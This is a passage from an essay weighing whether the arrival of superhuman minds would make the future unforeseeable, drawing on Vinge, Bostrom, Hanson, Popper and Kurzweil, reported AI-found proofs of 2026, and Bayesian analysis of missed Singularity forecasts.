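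Competition causes a different problem, because knowing that several superhuman minds are all brilliant does not help us predict which will prevail when they want incompatible things. The Elo formula, for example, depends only on the difference between the players' ratings, so two equally good superhuman programs each have an expected score of 0.5, however far both are above us. The result of such a conflict may also be something none of them wanted. In his replies to the 1998 commentators, Vinge sketched an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind will win for good. The race gets faster until both sides take enormous risks in its last hours, and he thought it might end in extinction. Bostrom was more hopeful about prediction in such cases. He expected economic reasoning to explain some of the behaviour of independent competitors, much as it can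 explain why a shortage raises prices even though it cannot be used to predict who will buy what.

The most serious gap may be that nobody has observed a superhuman mind acting in the world at large. Elo ratings summarize past games, so a player who has never played has no rating. They also depend on the assumption that skill lies on a single scale. If A scores 0.91 against B and B scores 0.91 against C, the formula gives A an 800-point advantage over C and a score of 0.99, even if A and C have never met. This works well enough in chess. It would fail for three players of rock, paper, scissors who each always make a different choice, because each beats one of the others and loses to the other. We would have to observe superhuman minds in the world to find out whether competence there is more like chess.

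### Limits that bind any mind

Some limits apply to every agent, so we can predict them without knowing a mind's goals. In his 1998 comment, Nielsen gave several examples from physics. According to special relativity, a signal that travelled faster than light could be used to send messages into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible. The nearest star after the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so if relativity is right, no mind on Earth, however intelligent, can send a message there and get a reply in less than about 8.4 years.

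His best example is the theorem that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Quantum mechanics is linear, so a device that turns a into one output and b into another must turn the combination a + b into the sum of those outputs. A device that copies both a and b turns a into aa and b into bb, so it must turn a + b into aa + bb. But two copies of a + b would be (a + b)(a + b) = aa + ab + ba + bb, which is a different state, so the device fails to copy a + b. (This leaves out the constants that make the probabilities add up to one.) The proof doesn't depend on who builds the device, so it applies to a superintelligence as much as to us.

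Computation has limits too. Nielsen cited Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logical circuit from only a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently in general. Extra speed helps little with problems like this. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps for an input of size n, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second needs about 40,000 years when n is 100. A computer a million times as fast needs only about 15 days, but it needs about 40,000 years when n is 120.

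Nielsen complained that researchers had resolved virtually none of the important questions of this kind. AI has since resolved some of them. For example, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs in November of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant about the permanent. The permanent of an n × n table of numbers is the sum of all products that take one number from each row and each column. The determinant, which is the same sum with some of the signs reversed, is easy to compute. But the proofs show that no method built only from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, and this limit also applies to the AI systems that proved it.

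A second result from the same week shows the risk of guessing where the limits lie. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, and researchers have looked for the smallest possible exponent since the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. OpenAI's models proved that it is exactly 9/4. If we ignore constant factors, multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows therefore takes about a billion steps, instead of the hundred million that an exponent of 2 would allow. The limit existed before anyone proved it, but an expert who used the accepted guess to forecast what superhuman machines could do would have been wrong.

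The safest prediction about superhuman minds is that they will be subject to the established limits of mathematics and physics, but those limits rule out very little. A machine that cannot solve every case of a hard problem may still solve the cases it encounters, or find approximate answers that work just as well. We also cannot infer from the light-speed limit whether such minds would make the world far better or ruin it.

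### Incentives and the makers' values

In a 1998 comment, Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would send out a wave of colonisation in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the wave would have a radius of 500 light years after a thousand years. He did not explain his reasoning in the comment, but it is presumably that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so a superintelligence would have a reason to collect them.

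The prediction doesn't hold for every goal, since a mind that wanted only to look after one planet might have no reason to leave it. The prediction is more likely to hold if there are many minds, because the ones that expand will end up with most of the territory even if the others don't. Bostrom's expectation also makes it harder to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, since an expanding one should eventually become visible or reach us. Either there are none near enough, or some of them do not behave as he expects.

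Hanson had offered one of his own papers that July as an example of deriving mathematical predictions about life after the Singularity from first principles. Dan Clemmensen replied on the email list that the paper was well reasoned but started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what would motivate it. This is a fair objection to any argument from incentives, because such arguments have to assume that agents of a certain kind exist.

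Bostrom's boldest suggestion was what he called the track hypothesis, which he put forward tentatively. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence its values.
2. It will not change its most fundamental values, because by those values it would have no reason to.
3. Its technology will be powerful enough to make the world conform to them.
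4. Only a fairly small number of values are plausible, namely those that many of the most influential people hold at the time.
5. So the future will probably follow one of a small number of tracks, each ending in a world that contains as much as possible of what the corresponding value favours.

If this is right, forecasting the far future means forecasting what certain people will want, which doesn't require superhuman intelligence. The argument about Kasparov then applies to the whole world. If we know the goal and trust the player to reach it, we can predict the outcome.

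Bostrom himself noticed several problems. Even if we knew that the goal was pleasure, we might struggle to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most of it, or be unable to imagine living in such a world. The machine might also get values that nobody intended. In 1998 he thought this would require a serious mistake by its makers, but *Superintelligence* (2014) treats it as a central danger, because it is very hard to specify a goal without leaving out something important. If makers often fail in this way, step 1 doesn't give us a short list of tracks, because there are far more values that machines could acquire by accident than values that people hold. His own example was a superintelligence that turns the matter of the universe into park benches.

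Step 3 also assumes a single winner, or several with the same values. If power is divided between minds with different values, the outcome may be a compromise that maximises none of those values, and forecasting it would require knowing the minds' relative strength.

### An attempt at real detail

Hanson later tried to show how much ordinary social science can predict. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of "ems", or emulations, human minds that run on computers. He assumes that engineers learn to scan a brain in enough detail to copy its workings before anyone writes equally capable software from scratch. He then applies standard economics to this society. Since an employer can copy a good worker for the price of the hardware, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand humans, chosen because they work exceptionally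 well. They live in a few very dense cities, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. The economy doubles about once a month, while ordinary people retire and live off their investments.

Some critics accepted Hanson's starting point but disputed what follows from it. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argued that employers would copy the most docile and selfless workers they could find, so ems would be much more like obedient robots than Hanson describes. The writer Scott Alexander thought Hanson's picture was not strange enough, because people able to run minds on computers would probably soon be able to alter them, and would have every reason to remove whatever did not help with the work. If either critic is right about what the minds would be like, much of the rest of the book would have to change.

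A detailed forecast also has many chances to go wrong. If a book makes twenty independent predictions and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Hanson does not need them all to be right, since a scenario that is correct in half its details would still be far more informative than no forecast. He also argues with Caplan and Alexander the way economists argue about real labour markets, with reasons that each side can examine, which would make no sense if the subject were completely opaque.

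But Hanson says little in the book about minds that are qualitatively better than ours. An em is a human mind running fast, which Vinge called weak superhumanity, so Hanson can rely on what psychologists and economists know about people. He expects the age of ems to last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaces it. For an em that runs a thousand times as fast as a human, two years would feel like two thousand. The minds Vinge worried about would first appear after that, in a period Hanson does not try to describe in the same detail.

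### The goldfish

Vinge's main reason for thinking that superhuman minds would be beyond us was an analogy with animals, in which we would be to such a mind what a goldfish is to us. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he says that nobody could explain our world to a goldfish in a way that would mean anything to it. He told Orban that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. He also told Lightspeed that he had chosen the name "singularity" because only a few types of information can come out of a black hole. That comparison is weaker than the goldfish one because it allows some information to get through.

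Hanson answered in 1998 that humans may already have crossed the threshold that matters for understanding smarter minds, because we have general language and can think abstractly. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and restricted ones. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, rather than because they are far below us on a single scale of intelligence. In his view, a better mind would have many more ideas, but somebody could explain them to us.

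The theory of computation partly supports Hanson. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single simple machine can carry out the steps of any other computing machine, given the right instructions and enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can do the same. So if a superhuman mind is a computation, a person could follow each step of its reasoning.

In practice this may be of very little use. If a machine performs 10¹⁵ elementary steps in a second, a person checking one step a second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to get through them. A person can also follow every step of a calculation without seeing what it is for, as people do when they do long division by rote. To understand a long argument, people have to compress it into a few ideas they can hold in mind together. Hanson's reply makes it plausible that we could understand any idea that has a short enough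 explanation in terms we can learn, but it doesn't show that all the important ideas of a superhuman mind would have such an explanation.

People on LessWrong, an online forum, have debated whether it matters if a machine could think a thought that no human could ever understand. In DragonGod's thread *why do people think humans are stupid*, one commenter had no idea whether a machine could do this and saw no practical importance in the question. That seems right for someone facing a hostile machine, since it could defeat us with an idea that would take us a century to follow as surely as with one we could never follow. The question matters more for Vinge's claim, which was about what we could understand rather than who would win.

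Hal Finney had given a different reply in the 1998 email discussion, using insects instead of goldfish. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but its behaviour reflects a crude model of them as large animals to avoid, which works fairly well because some people do catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have thrived on their contact with people. Finney concluded that we might likewise get some simple things right about superhuman minds while missing nearly all of their thinking. This is not very reassuring, because a farmer who ploughs up a meadow does far more harm to butterflies than a child with a net, and avoiding large animals doesn't protect them from the plough.

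### What the proofs of 2026 add

Until recently this debate had to rely on analogies, because no machine had produced ideas that went beyond the best experts in a difficult field. The AI proofs of 2026 provide some direct evidence. One settled a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 about formulas that turn a string of zeros and ones into a number between 0 and 1. Roughly, if such a formula is simple and its output varies a good deal, at least one input must noticeably affect the output. Swayne (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that, as one consequence, quantum computers can get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data only on problems with some structure.

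Human experts had tried hard to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson welcomed a 19-page attempt by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein that involved all the concepts he thought a proof would need, but it turned out to contain an error. In November 2026 an AI system found a proof on the third day of its search. The experts had not foreseen the argument and had to study it afterwards. According to InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), independent review was still under way in early November, and four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were working through the proof and preparing a shorter account for other mathematicians.

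An AI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*), which most experts had already expected to be true. They foresaw the result but not the proof, like the weak chess player who foresees the result of a game but not the moves. With matrix multiplication, many experts got the result wrong too. The timing was hard to foresee in both cases. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that somebody at dinner asked whether AI would need several more years to prove that hypothesis, and that he woke up the next morning to the news that it had.

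On Vinge's claim about understanding, the case of Aaronson and Ambainis mildly supports Hanson, since they are preparing a shorter account of a proof and presumably expect to understand it. People can learn an argument they failed to find, just as students can follow many proofs they could never have invented. The evidence from the other proofs is more mixed. OpenAI released 372 results on one day in October, and Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that almost nobody had understood any of them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems. She described the proof as so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help, and its central construction as "some alien craziness". She asked an OpenAI model to state clearly what one part of the construction achieves, and it assembled a statement from claims scattered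 across the paper. A goldfish cannot ask for an explanation as Moshkovitz did, so her case counts against the analogy, though it also means that people's understanding may come to depend on the machines.

People can also know that a result is true without understanding why. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that an AI proof of one of his favourite open problems was correct before he had studied it, partly because there was reportedly a Lean version. A month earlier, he had tried an AI model on the same problem, and it had made little progress.

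All this evidence comes from mathematics, where, as in chess, people state the goal and the rules are fixed. The systems also learned from human writing, so experts have a good chance of connecting the results with familiar concepts. A much stronger system might develop its own concepts and build on them for the equivalent of centuries before anyone asked it to explain. Even if experts come to understand all the proofs of 2026, that will be only weak evidence that they could understand such a system, just as a person who can follow a lecture one year above their level might be lost in one ten years above it. And only mathematics has anything like Lean. If a superhuman machine recommended a new economic plan for a country, no program could certify that it was good, and people who couldn't follow the reasoning would have to trust the machine or wait for the results.

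## Whether the limit on foresight is special to the Singularity

Almost nobody foresaw the mathematical proofs of 2026, but the same is true of calculus and antibiotics. If people can never foresee discoveries, the difficulty of seeing past the Singularity is not new, and defenders like Vinge need some other reason to treat it as special. This argument is also risky for critics, since it might rule out their own forecasts, such as Modis's prediction that computing will soon level off.

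### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that nobody can predict the course of history. His target was "historicism", by which he meant theories that claim to find the laws of historical development and use them to foretell the future, as Marx's did. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the version from the preface to Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which has five steps:

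1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which needs such a theory, collapses.

McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to lead to mass starvation. He could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

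The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which Popper supported by remarking that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, the predictor would have to work out a result in order to predict it, and would then already have it. This doesn't rule out a faster mind predicting a slower one's results, so superhuman minds might foresee what human scientists would discover. But if Popper is right, they could not foresee their own discoveries any better than we can foresee ours.

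Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's remark about tomorrow's knowledge is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. Similarly, students can't answer the exam questions they don't know the answers to, but it doesn't follow that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that people will discover much that nobody expects, but argues that we believe this because of experience rather than logic, and that we could still know some important things about the future.

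Popper allowed some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has this conditional form. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 is much closer to what Popper attacked. The blog post *The same old historicism, now on AI* applies Popper's criticism to Kurzweil and other futurists. It objects only to presenting their predictions as science, not to the predictions themselves.

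### The wheel and the television

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's idea with a story. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that describing the wheel amounts to inventing it, so its invention is no longer in the future. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires already having the concept.

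The story works because the forecaster describes the wheel by its parts. If the forecaster had predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads over land, the friend would have understood, and no one would yet have invented the wheel. The Mises Wire article gives the real example of people who predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a television set, because they could say what it would do.

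"Superintelligence" is like "television" because it describes what a mind can do, not how to build one. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Vinge wrote in 1983 that the technical process leading to the Singularity "cannot yet be predicted", but also that it was "not important". Popper and MacIntyre give strong reasons to think that nobody can predict the content of a new idea, but their arguments leave open whether we can predict that someone will solve a problem we can already state.

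Such a prediction still needs evidence. Some comes from inventions that several people made independently. In *Convergence*, Kelly (2010) lists five inventors of the electric telegraph, three of logarithms, and two scientists who predicted the existence of Neptune in 1846. If several people reach the same result separately, it probably didn't depend on one person's genius, and a well-informed observer might have predicted it. But such lists leave out problems that many people tried and failed to solve, such as how to turn lead into gold. Even a useful and fairly simple invention can take a very long time. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, yet there is no good evidence that anyone in the Americas built a cart before Europeans arrived. A forecaster there who expected carts within a generation would have been wrong by many centuries.

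People can also sometimes predict how fast knowledge will grow. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that a chip would hold about 65,000 components by 1975, roughly a thousand times as many as when he wrote. He was close to right, although he could not have described the designs. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, may be halving about every 13 years. If so, keeping progress steady takes twice as much effort every 13 years. Fisher and Severini count this against the expectation of faster progress. That is fair if research effort grows slowly, but AI systems that do research could make it grow much faster than productivity falls.

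Popper had another objection, which I think does more damage to Kurzweil than the argument about future knowledge.

He distinguished trends from laws because a trend depends on conditions that can change, so it may last for thousands of years and then change within a decade. His example was population growth, whose rate peaked little more than ten years after his book came out. Trends can still be useful over short periods. A former analyst at the research firm Gartner, commenting on the blog post about historicism, reported that audits had found about 82% of the team's predictions correct, but also said that making five-year predictions for long enough leads to humility or denial. The 82% figure means little unless we know how hard the predictions were.

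A critic can fairly say that people normally can't know what will be invented. Nobody in 1800 could have described the internet, and we don't say that a wall stood between 1800 and the present. This doesn't imply that superhuman minds won't come, so a defender can still predict them. But to claim that the limit on foresight is special to the Singularity, the defender needs to show that foresight will fail more suddenly than usual, or that people will be less able to catch up afterwards.

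### Fog or wall

Hanson proposed a "fog of possibilities" instead of Vinge's wall. He conceded that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to foresee, but he thought our vision would fade into the fog "as usual".

A gradual loss of foresight can look sudden if progress speeds up. Suppose that each year of progress at today's pace reduces a forecast's reliability to 95% of its previous level. After 20 years its reliability is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and after 25 years it is about 28%. If progress instead becomes ten times as fast after year 20, the next five years contain fifty years' worth of progress, and reliability falls to about 3% by year 25. The loss is sudden in calendar time, although the relation between progress and reliability hasn't changed. Hanson could therefore be right that there is only fog, even if progress speeds up enough to make it look like the wall Vinge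 describes.

Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, many possible entry points and a moving position. He thought most people had already reached this horizon, since nobody had an adequate model of how civilisation develops. He expected large research organisations to see further than individuals. He also distrusted simple projections, and recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

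If Chislenko is right, anyone who claims that the future is opaque after 2045 must also say to whom it is opaque. There could still be an objective horizon, a date beyond which even the best-informed unenhanced people can foresee very little, and Vinge's claim depends on there being one.

Tyler argues in *Against The Singularity* that this horizon moves away as we approach it, so it does not correspond to any future event. He points out that different things become unpredictable at different distances, and he expects better data, models and computers to let people see further ahead. Michael Lorrey took a similar view in the 1998 email discussion, writing that the singularity is "ALWAYS in the future" because people's ability to imagine possibilities will grow with their intelligence.

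Whether the horizon moves away depends on how quickly foresight shrinks, if at all. Suppose the best forecasters in 2026 can see 20 years ahead. If they can still see 20 years ahead in 2036, their horizon has moved from 2046 to 2056, as Tyler would expect. If they can see only ten years ahead in 2036, the horizon has stayed at 2046, and they are approaching something like a wall. Tyler thinks that improvements in forecasting outweigh the growing complexity of the world, but he gives no measurements. AI could both help people make forecasts and speed up the changes they are trying to forecast.

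Even if the limit on foresight always recedes as people approach it, superhuman minds could still arrive. The first would appear on a particular date, no matter how much people had foreseen about it.

### When a model breaks

Tyler also objects to the idea that the Singularity is the point where our models of the future break down. He argues that a model breaking down is "a problem with your model", not an event in the future. Some thinkers may find that they can't reason about superhuman machines, but that shows a limit in their own thinking.

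Tyler is right that bafflement is poor evidence of an event, but a model can fail because something real has happened. A formula for the volume of water may work well from 20°C to 90°C and fail completely just above 100°C because the water has boiled. Tyler compares the Singularity with the singularities of physics, which he regards as flaws in older theories. But the theory that fails at the centre of a black hole fails in an extreme situation that really exists.

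His more useful point is that highly intelligent machines would break only some of our models. Tables of future eclipses would still be correct unless the machines changed the Moon's orbit, but a model of wages that assumes only people can do skilled work would fail. Anyone who predicts a general breakdown should therefore say which models will fail and what change will cause the failure. Vinge names the change, the arrival of superhuman minds, but he has to support that prediction with something other than the difficulty of imagining what would follow.

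### Kelly's moving Singularity

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006), Kevin Kelly argued that one of Kurzweil's charts would put the Singularity at "now" whenever anyone drew it. The chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it was until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking towards the present.

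Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present. When Kevin Drum, who wrote for the *Washington Monthly*, extended it, the Singularity appeared to be happening already. Kelly added that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown the Singularity happening then.

For example, a chart might show events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, each half as long ago as the one before. The gap after each event is half its age, so the gaps are 4,000 years, then 2,000, then 1,000. Plotting the gaps against the ages on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. Infinitely many such events would fit before time zero, which is the day somebody draws the chart.

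Kelly overstates the point when he claims that any function plotted on such axes will show a singularity now. If major events came every 50 years, the gaps would all be equal and the line would be flat. But the way people choose events can produce the slope, because most people know the recent past in more detail than the distant past. Suppose someone picks three events from between 10 and 100 years ago, three from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis. Each event is then about 2.15 times as old as the next, and the gap after it is about 54% of its age. This is true whenever the chart is drawn, so Franklin could have drawn a line as straight as Kurzweil's.

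The chart would also be a poor way to find the date a real acceleration was heading for. Suppose the gap after every event is half the time remaining until 2000, and Franklin draws the chart in 1800. For an event a million years before 1800, the gap is 500,100 years. If the process were heading for 1800 instead, the gap would be 500,000 years, too small a difference to see on the chart. For an event in 1700, the gaps would be 150 years and 50 years. Only the last few points can be used to tell the two dates apart, and the choice of events matters most for those points.

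In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear and the technologies behind the trend will not run out. This is correct. On a logarithmic axis, a line can pass from 100 years ago to ten, to one and to a tenth of a year, but it never reaches the present or the future. Kurzweil added that the charts were meant only to show that change had accelerated. As an example of how smooth growth can transform the world, he noted that only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000. Growth from 10 million to 80 million had the same shape but changed far more.

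His reply deals with Drum's extension but not with the choice of events. If people's uneven knowledge of the past produces the slope, the chart does not show acceleration either. Kurzweil had dealt with part of this problem in his 2005 book by combining fifteen lists of major events from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists show a similar pattern, which is good evidence against the suspicion that he chose events to suit his theory. Fisher and Severini also note that much of the data in the book came from research by Modis, who rejects Kurzweil's conclusion.

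But the lists are not fully independent. Their compilers were all modern and probably knew more about the last few centuries than about the Stone Age. Agreement between fifteen people with the same bias does not remove the bias. Lists compiled in different centuries would be a better test. If a list from 1800 pointed to 1800 and a list from 1900 pointed to 1900, Kelly would be right about the charts. If both pointed to roughly the same later date, that would be evidence of a real process.

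Fisher and Severini describe a related case, in which the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal extraction, formulated a "Law of Acceleration", and predicted in 1909 that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He used a measured trend with ordinary dates, so his method did not force the singularity to fall in 1909. But he thought coal output was doubling about every ten years, which would have multiplied it by about 4,000 between 1900 and 2020, when it actually grew about tenfold.

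### What long forecasts depend on

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about the future of AI depend less on technical knowledge than on people's views of history. They identify three questions that any forecast must answer: whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far ahead people can sensibly make technological predictions, and whether innovations will come faster than the bottlenecks that hold them back. They argue that none of the answers can be scientifically proven.

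They find that many critics of the Singularity take the same risks as its defenders. Graeme Snooks, a systems theorist, accuses Kurzweil of unscientific historicism but wants to replace Kurzweil's model of history with a more dynamic one. Modis replaces exponentials with S-curves. Both still rely on patterns that cover enormous stretches of time. The economist Daron Acemoglu more cautiously limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. His position is more consistent with Popper's, because a forecast that progress will slow over the next century depends on future knowledge just as much as a forecast that it will explode.

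Proof is a very high standard, though, and evidence can bear on these questions without settling them. The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to deny that machines can do some of the most difficult intellectual work, even if people still disagree about whether the machines understand it. The results are much less informative about how far ahead anyone can forecast. Fisher and Severini also ask too much of defenders by requiring them to show that technology will keep growing exponentially. Good's argument requires only that machines can make large enough improvements to their successors, not that a trend lasts for centuries.

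Forecasts about society also differ from forecasts of eclipses because people react to them. McDonough points out that when Marx published his account of capitalism's weaknesses, he helped capitalists correct them and so avoid the revolution he predicted. Fisher and Severini describe the opposite effect in AI. They argue that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it. A forecaster therefore has to predict how people will respond to the forecast. This is a serious difficulty, but it is not special to the Singularity. Bankers face it when a rumour that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money.

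### Why Vinge kept the word

In a message of 19 September 1998, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the event as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", for two reasons. First, "horizon" sounded to him like earlier technological changes, which "the innate flexibility of the human mind" could accommodate. He thought the coming change would very likely be comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human being. Second, "horizon" suggests that the same traveller arrives on the other side, and he doubted that people's identities would survive a large enough change. He gave the example of a four-cell embryo that becomes a child, whom one could call an enhanced embryo only by leaving out nearly everything that matters.

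The example also shows that a very large difference can arise without a sudden break. An embryo becomes a child gradually, and the horizon metaphor does not stop being suitable at any particular minute. Vinge acknowledged that "horizon" has the advantage of implying ongoing change. His doubts about identity may be justified, but they concern who will experience the later world, not how much anyone can know about it beforehand.

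His point about flexibility is more relevant to foresight. A change can differ from earlier ones only in degree and still exceed a limit, just as one more lorry can bring down a bridge that has carried many others. But we don't know the limit of human flexibility. People have adapted to changes that their grandparents could not have imagined, and children whose parents had never seen a machine have become engineers. This suggests that the limit is high, but all of these changes came from other people.

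That may be the best reason to think the Singularity different in kind. When a person invents something by working out how it should function, at least that person understands it and can usually teach others. Popper's limit is therefore temporary for human discoveries, because people can learn an idea once someone has had it, even though they could not know it in advance. An invention by a superhuman mind may have no explanation short enough for people to follow. People have relied on things they did not understand before, such as willow bark, which they used against pain long before anyone knew why it worked. But if most important inventions came from minds that no human could follow, people would be unable to understand much of the world around them, even long after the inventions were made.

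## What would count against the prediction

Even if nobody can foresee what superhuman minds would invent, people can check whether such minds have arrived, but the check needs a date and an observable sign. A prediction that the Singularity will happen some day can never be proved false, because if it has not happened by 2100, it could still happen later. Only its arrival would settle the matter. No amount of waiting could prove the opposite claim, that the Singularity will never happen, though a single event could refute it.

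Philosophers call a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The claim that the Singularity will happen some day is hard to falsify, though a proof that no machine can outthink a human being would count heavily against it. The claim is still meaningful. "There is life somewhere else in the universe" has the same form, and astronomers look for evidence of it. But someone who predicts that the Singularity will happen some day learns almost nothing from a year in which it doesn't, and has little reason to be confident about the next year.

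Adding a date does little by itself to make the prediction testable. If someone predicts the Singularity by 2045 and life in 2046 seems much as before, they can say that it came quietly. To prevent this, a forecaster has to name beforehand a sign of the Singularity that both believers and doubters would recognise.

### How much a quiet year should count

Few forecasters bet everything on one year, so a missed date usually weakens a forecast without refuting it. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the size of the effect. Suppose you think it equally likely that the Singularity will come within the next hundred years, with the same chance in each year, and that it will never come. Twenty years then pass without it. If it was going to come within the century, the chance of twenty quiet years was 80%. If it was never going to come, the chance was 100%. The probability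 that it will still come is now

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

If someone gives a 50% probability to the hypothesis that a singularity will occur within a century, and considers it equally likely in each year, twenty years without one should lower that probability by only six points, to about 44%. It would be 33% after fifty years without one and about 9% after ninety. A hypothesis that also started at 50% but placed the event wholly within the first twenty years would be at zero once those years had passed. One that gave those years 60% of the probability would be at about 29%.

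A believer can reasonably keep believing after twenty uneventful years, provided they never expected much to happen in that time. But they can't reasonably start a new century each time and reset their estimate to 50%, because that ignores the evidence from the years that have passed.

Putting a number on a prediction does not make it testable. Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) proposed what they called a formal metric in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*. They listed nine abilities that a machine surpassing human intelligence would need, such as learning, creativity and initiative, and started each at 50%. They then raised the figures based on seven AI successes, including Deep Blue's victory at chess, using probabilities they assigned themselves. The average came to 83%, but they gave no date for the prediction.

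The evidence contains no failures, and an ability without any evidence stays at 50%, so it is hard to see what could have lowered the result. The average is also the wrong quantity for a machine that needs all nine abilities together. If the abilities are independent, the chance of having all nine is the product of their probabilities. Multiplying the final figures gives about 14%, mostly because two of them are still at 50% and another is at 60%.

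### The dated forecasts

Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. This counts against whatever model of progress led him to that forecast, but it does not refute him, because even a 60% forecast leaves a 40% chance that the event won't happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. As of December 2026, AI systems surpass the best mathematicians on many problems, but nobody has demonstrated one that meets Good's definition.

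The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010. Ten years later he moved the date to 2040. Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something new, but his first forecast should still count as a miss.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and four years remain until the later limit. He gave no probabilities, but if "surprised" meant a 10% chance that it would come after 2030, then someone who now divides their belief equally between his forecast and "never" should lower their belief in the forecast to about 9% if 2030 ends without such an intelligence. (This ignores the small chance he allowed for a date before 2005.) He also wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence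 within thirty years, by 2023. That is much harder to check, because people can have the means to do something without knowing it.

Kurzweil attached an unusually exact test to his prediction of human-level machines by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by then. Under the rules of the bet, three judges each converse by text with every contestant for two hours, and the machine must convince at least two of them that it is a person. Passing would be a fair sign that a machine converses like a person, but it would not show that the machine matches people at everything, which is what Kurzweil predicted.

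His date of 2045 rests partly on the price of computing, which people can measure. In the 2005 book he expected that by about 2020 a $1,000 device would match the raw computing power of a human brain, which he put at 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A popular graphics card that sold for $700 in 2020 performed about 3 × 10¹³ calculations a second, so $1,000 bought less than a two-hundredth of what he expected. The shortfall is smaller if one counts the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s. Reaching that from the 2020 figure would take about 41 doublings in 25 years, or one every seven months, whereas the computing power of chips has usually doubled about every two years.

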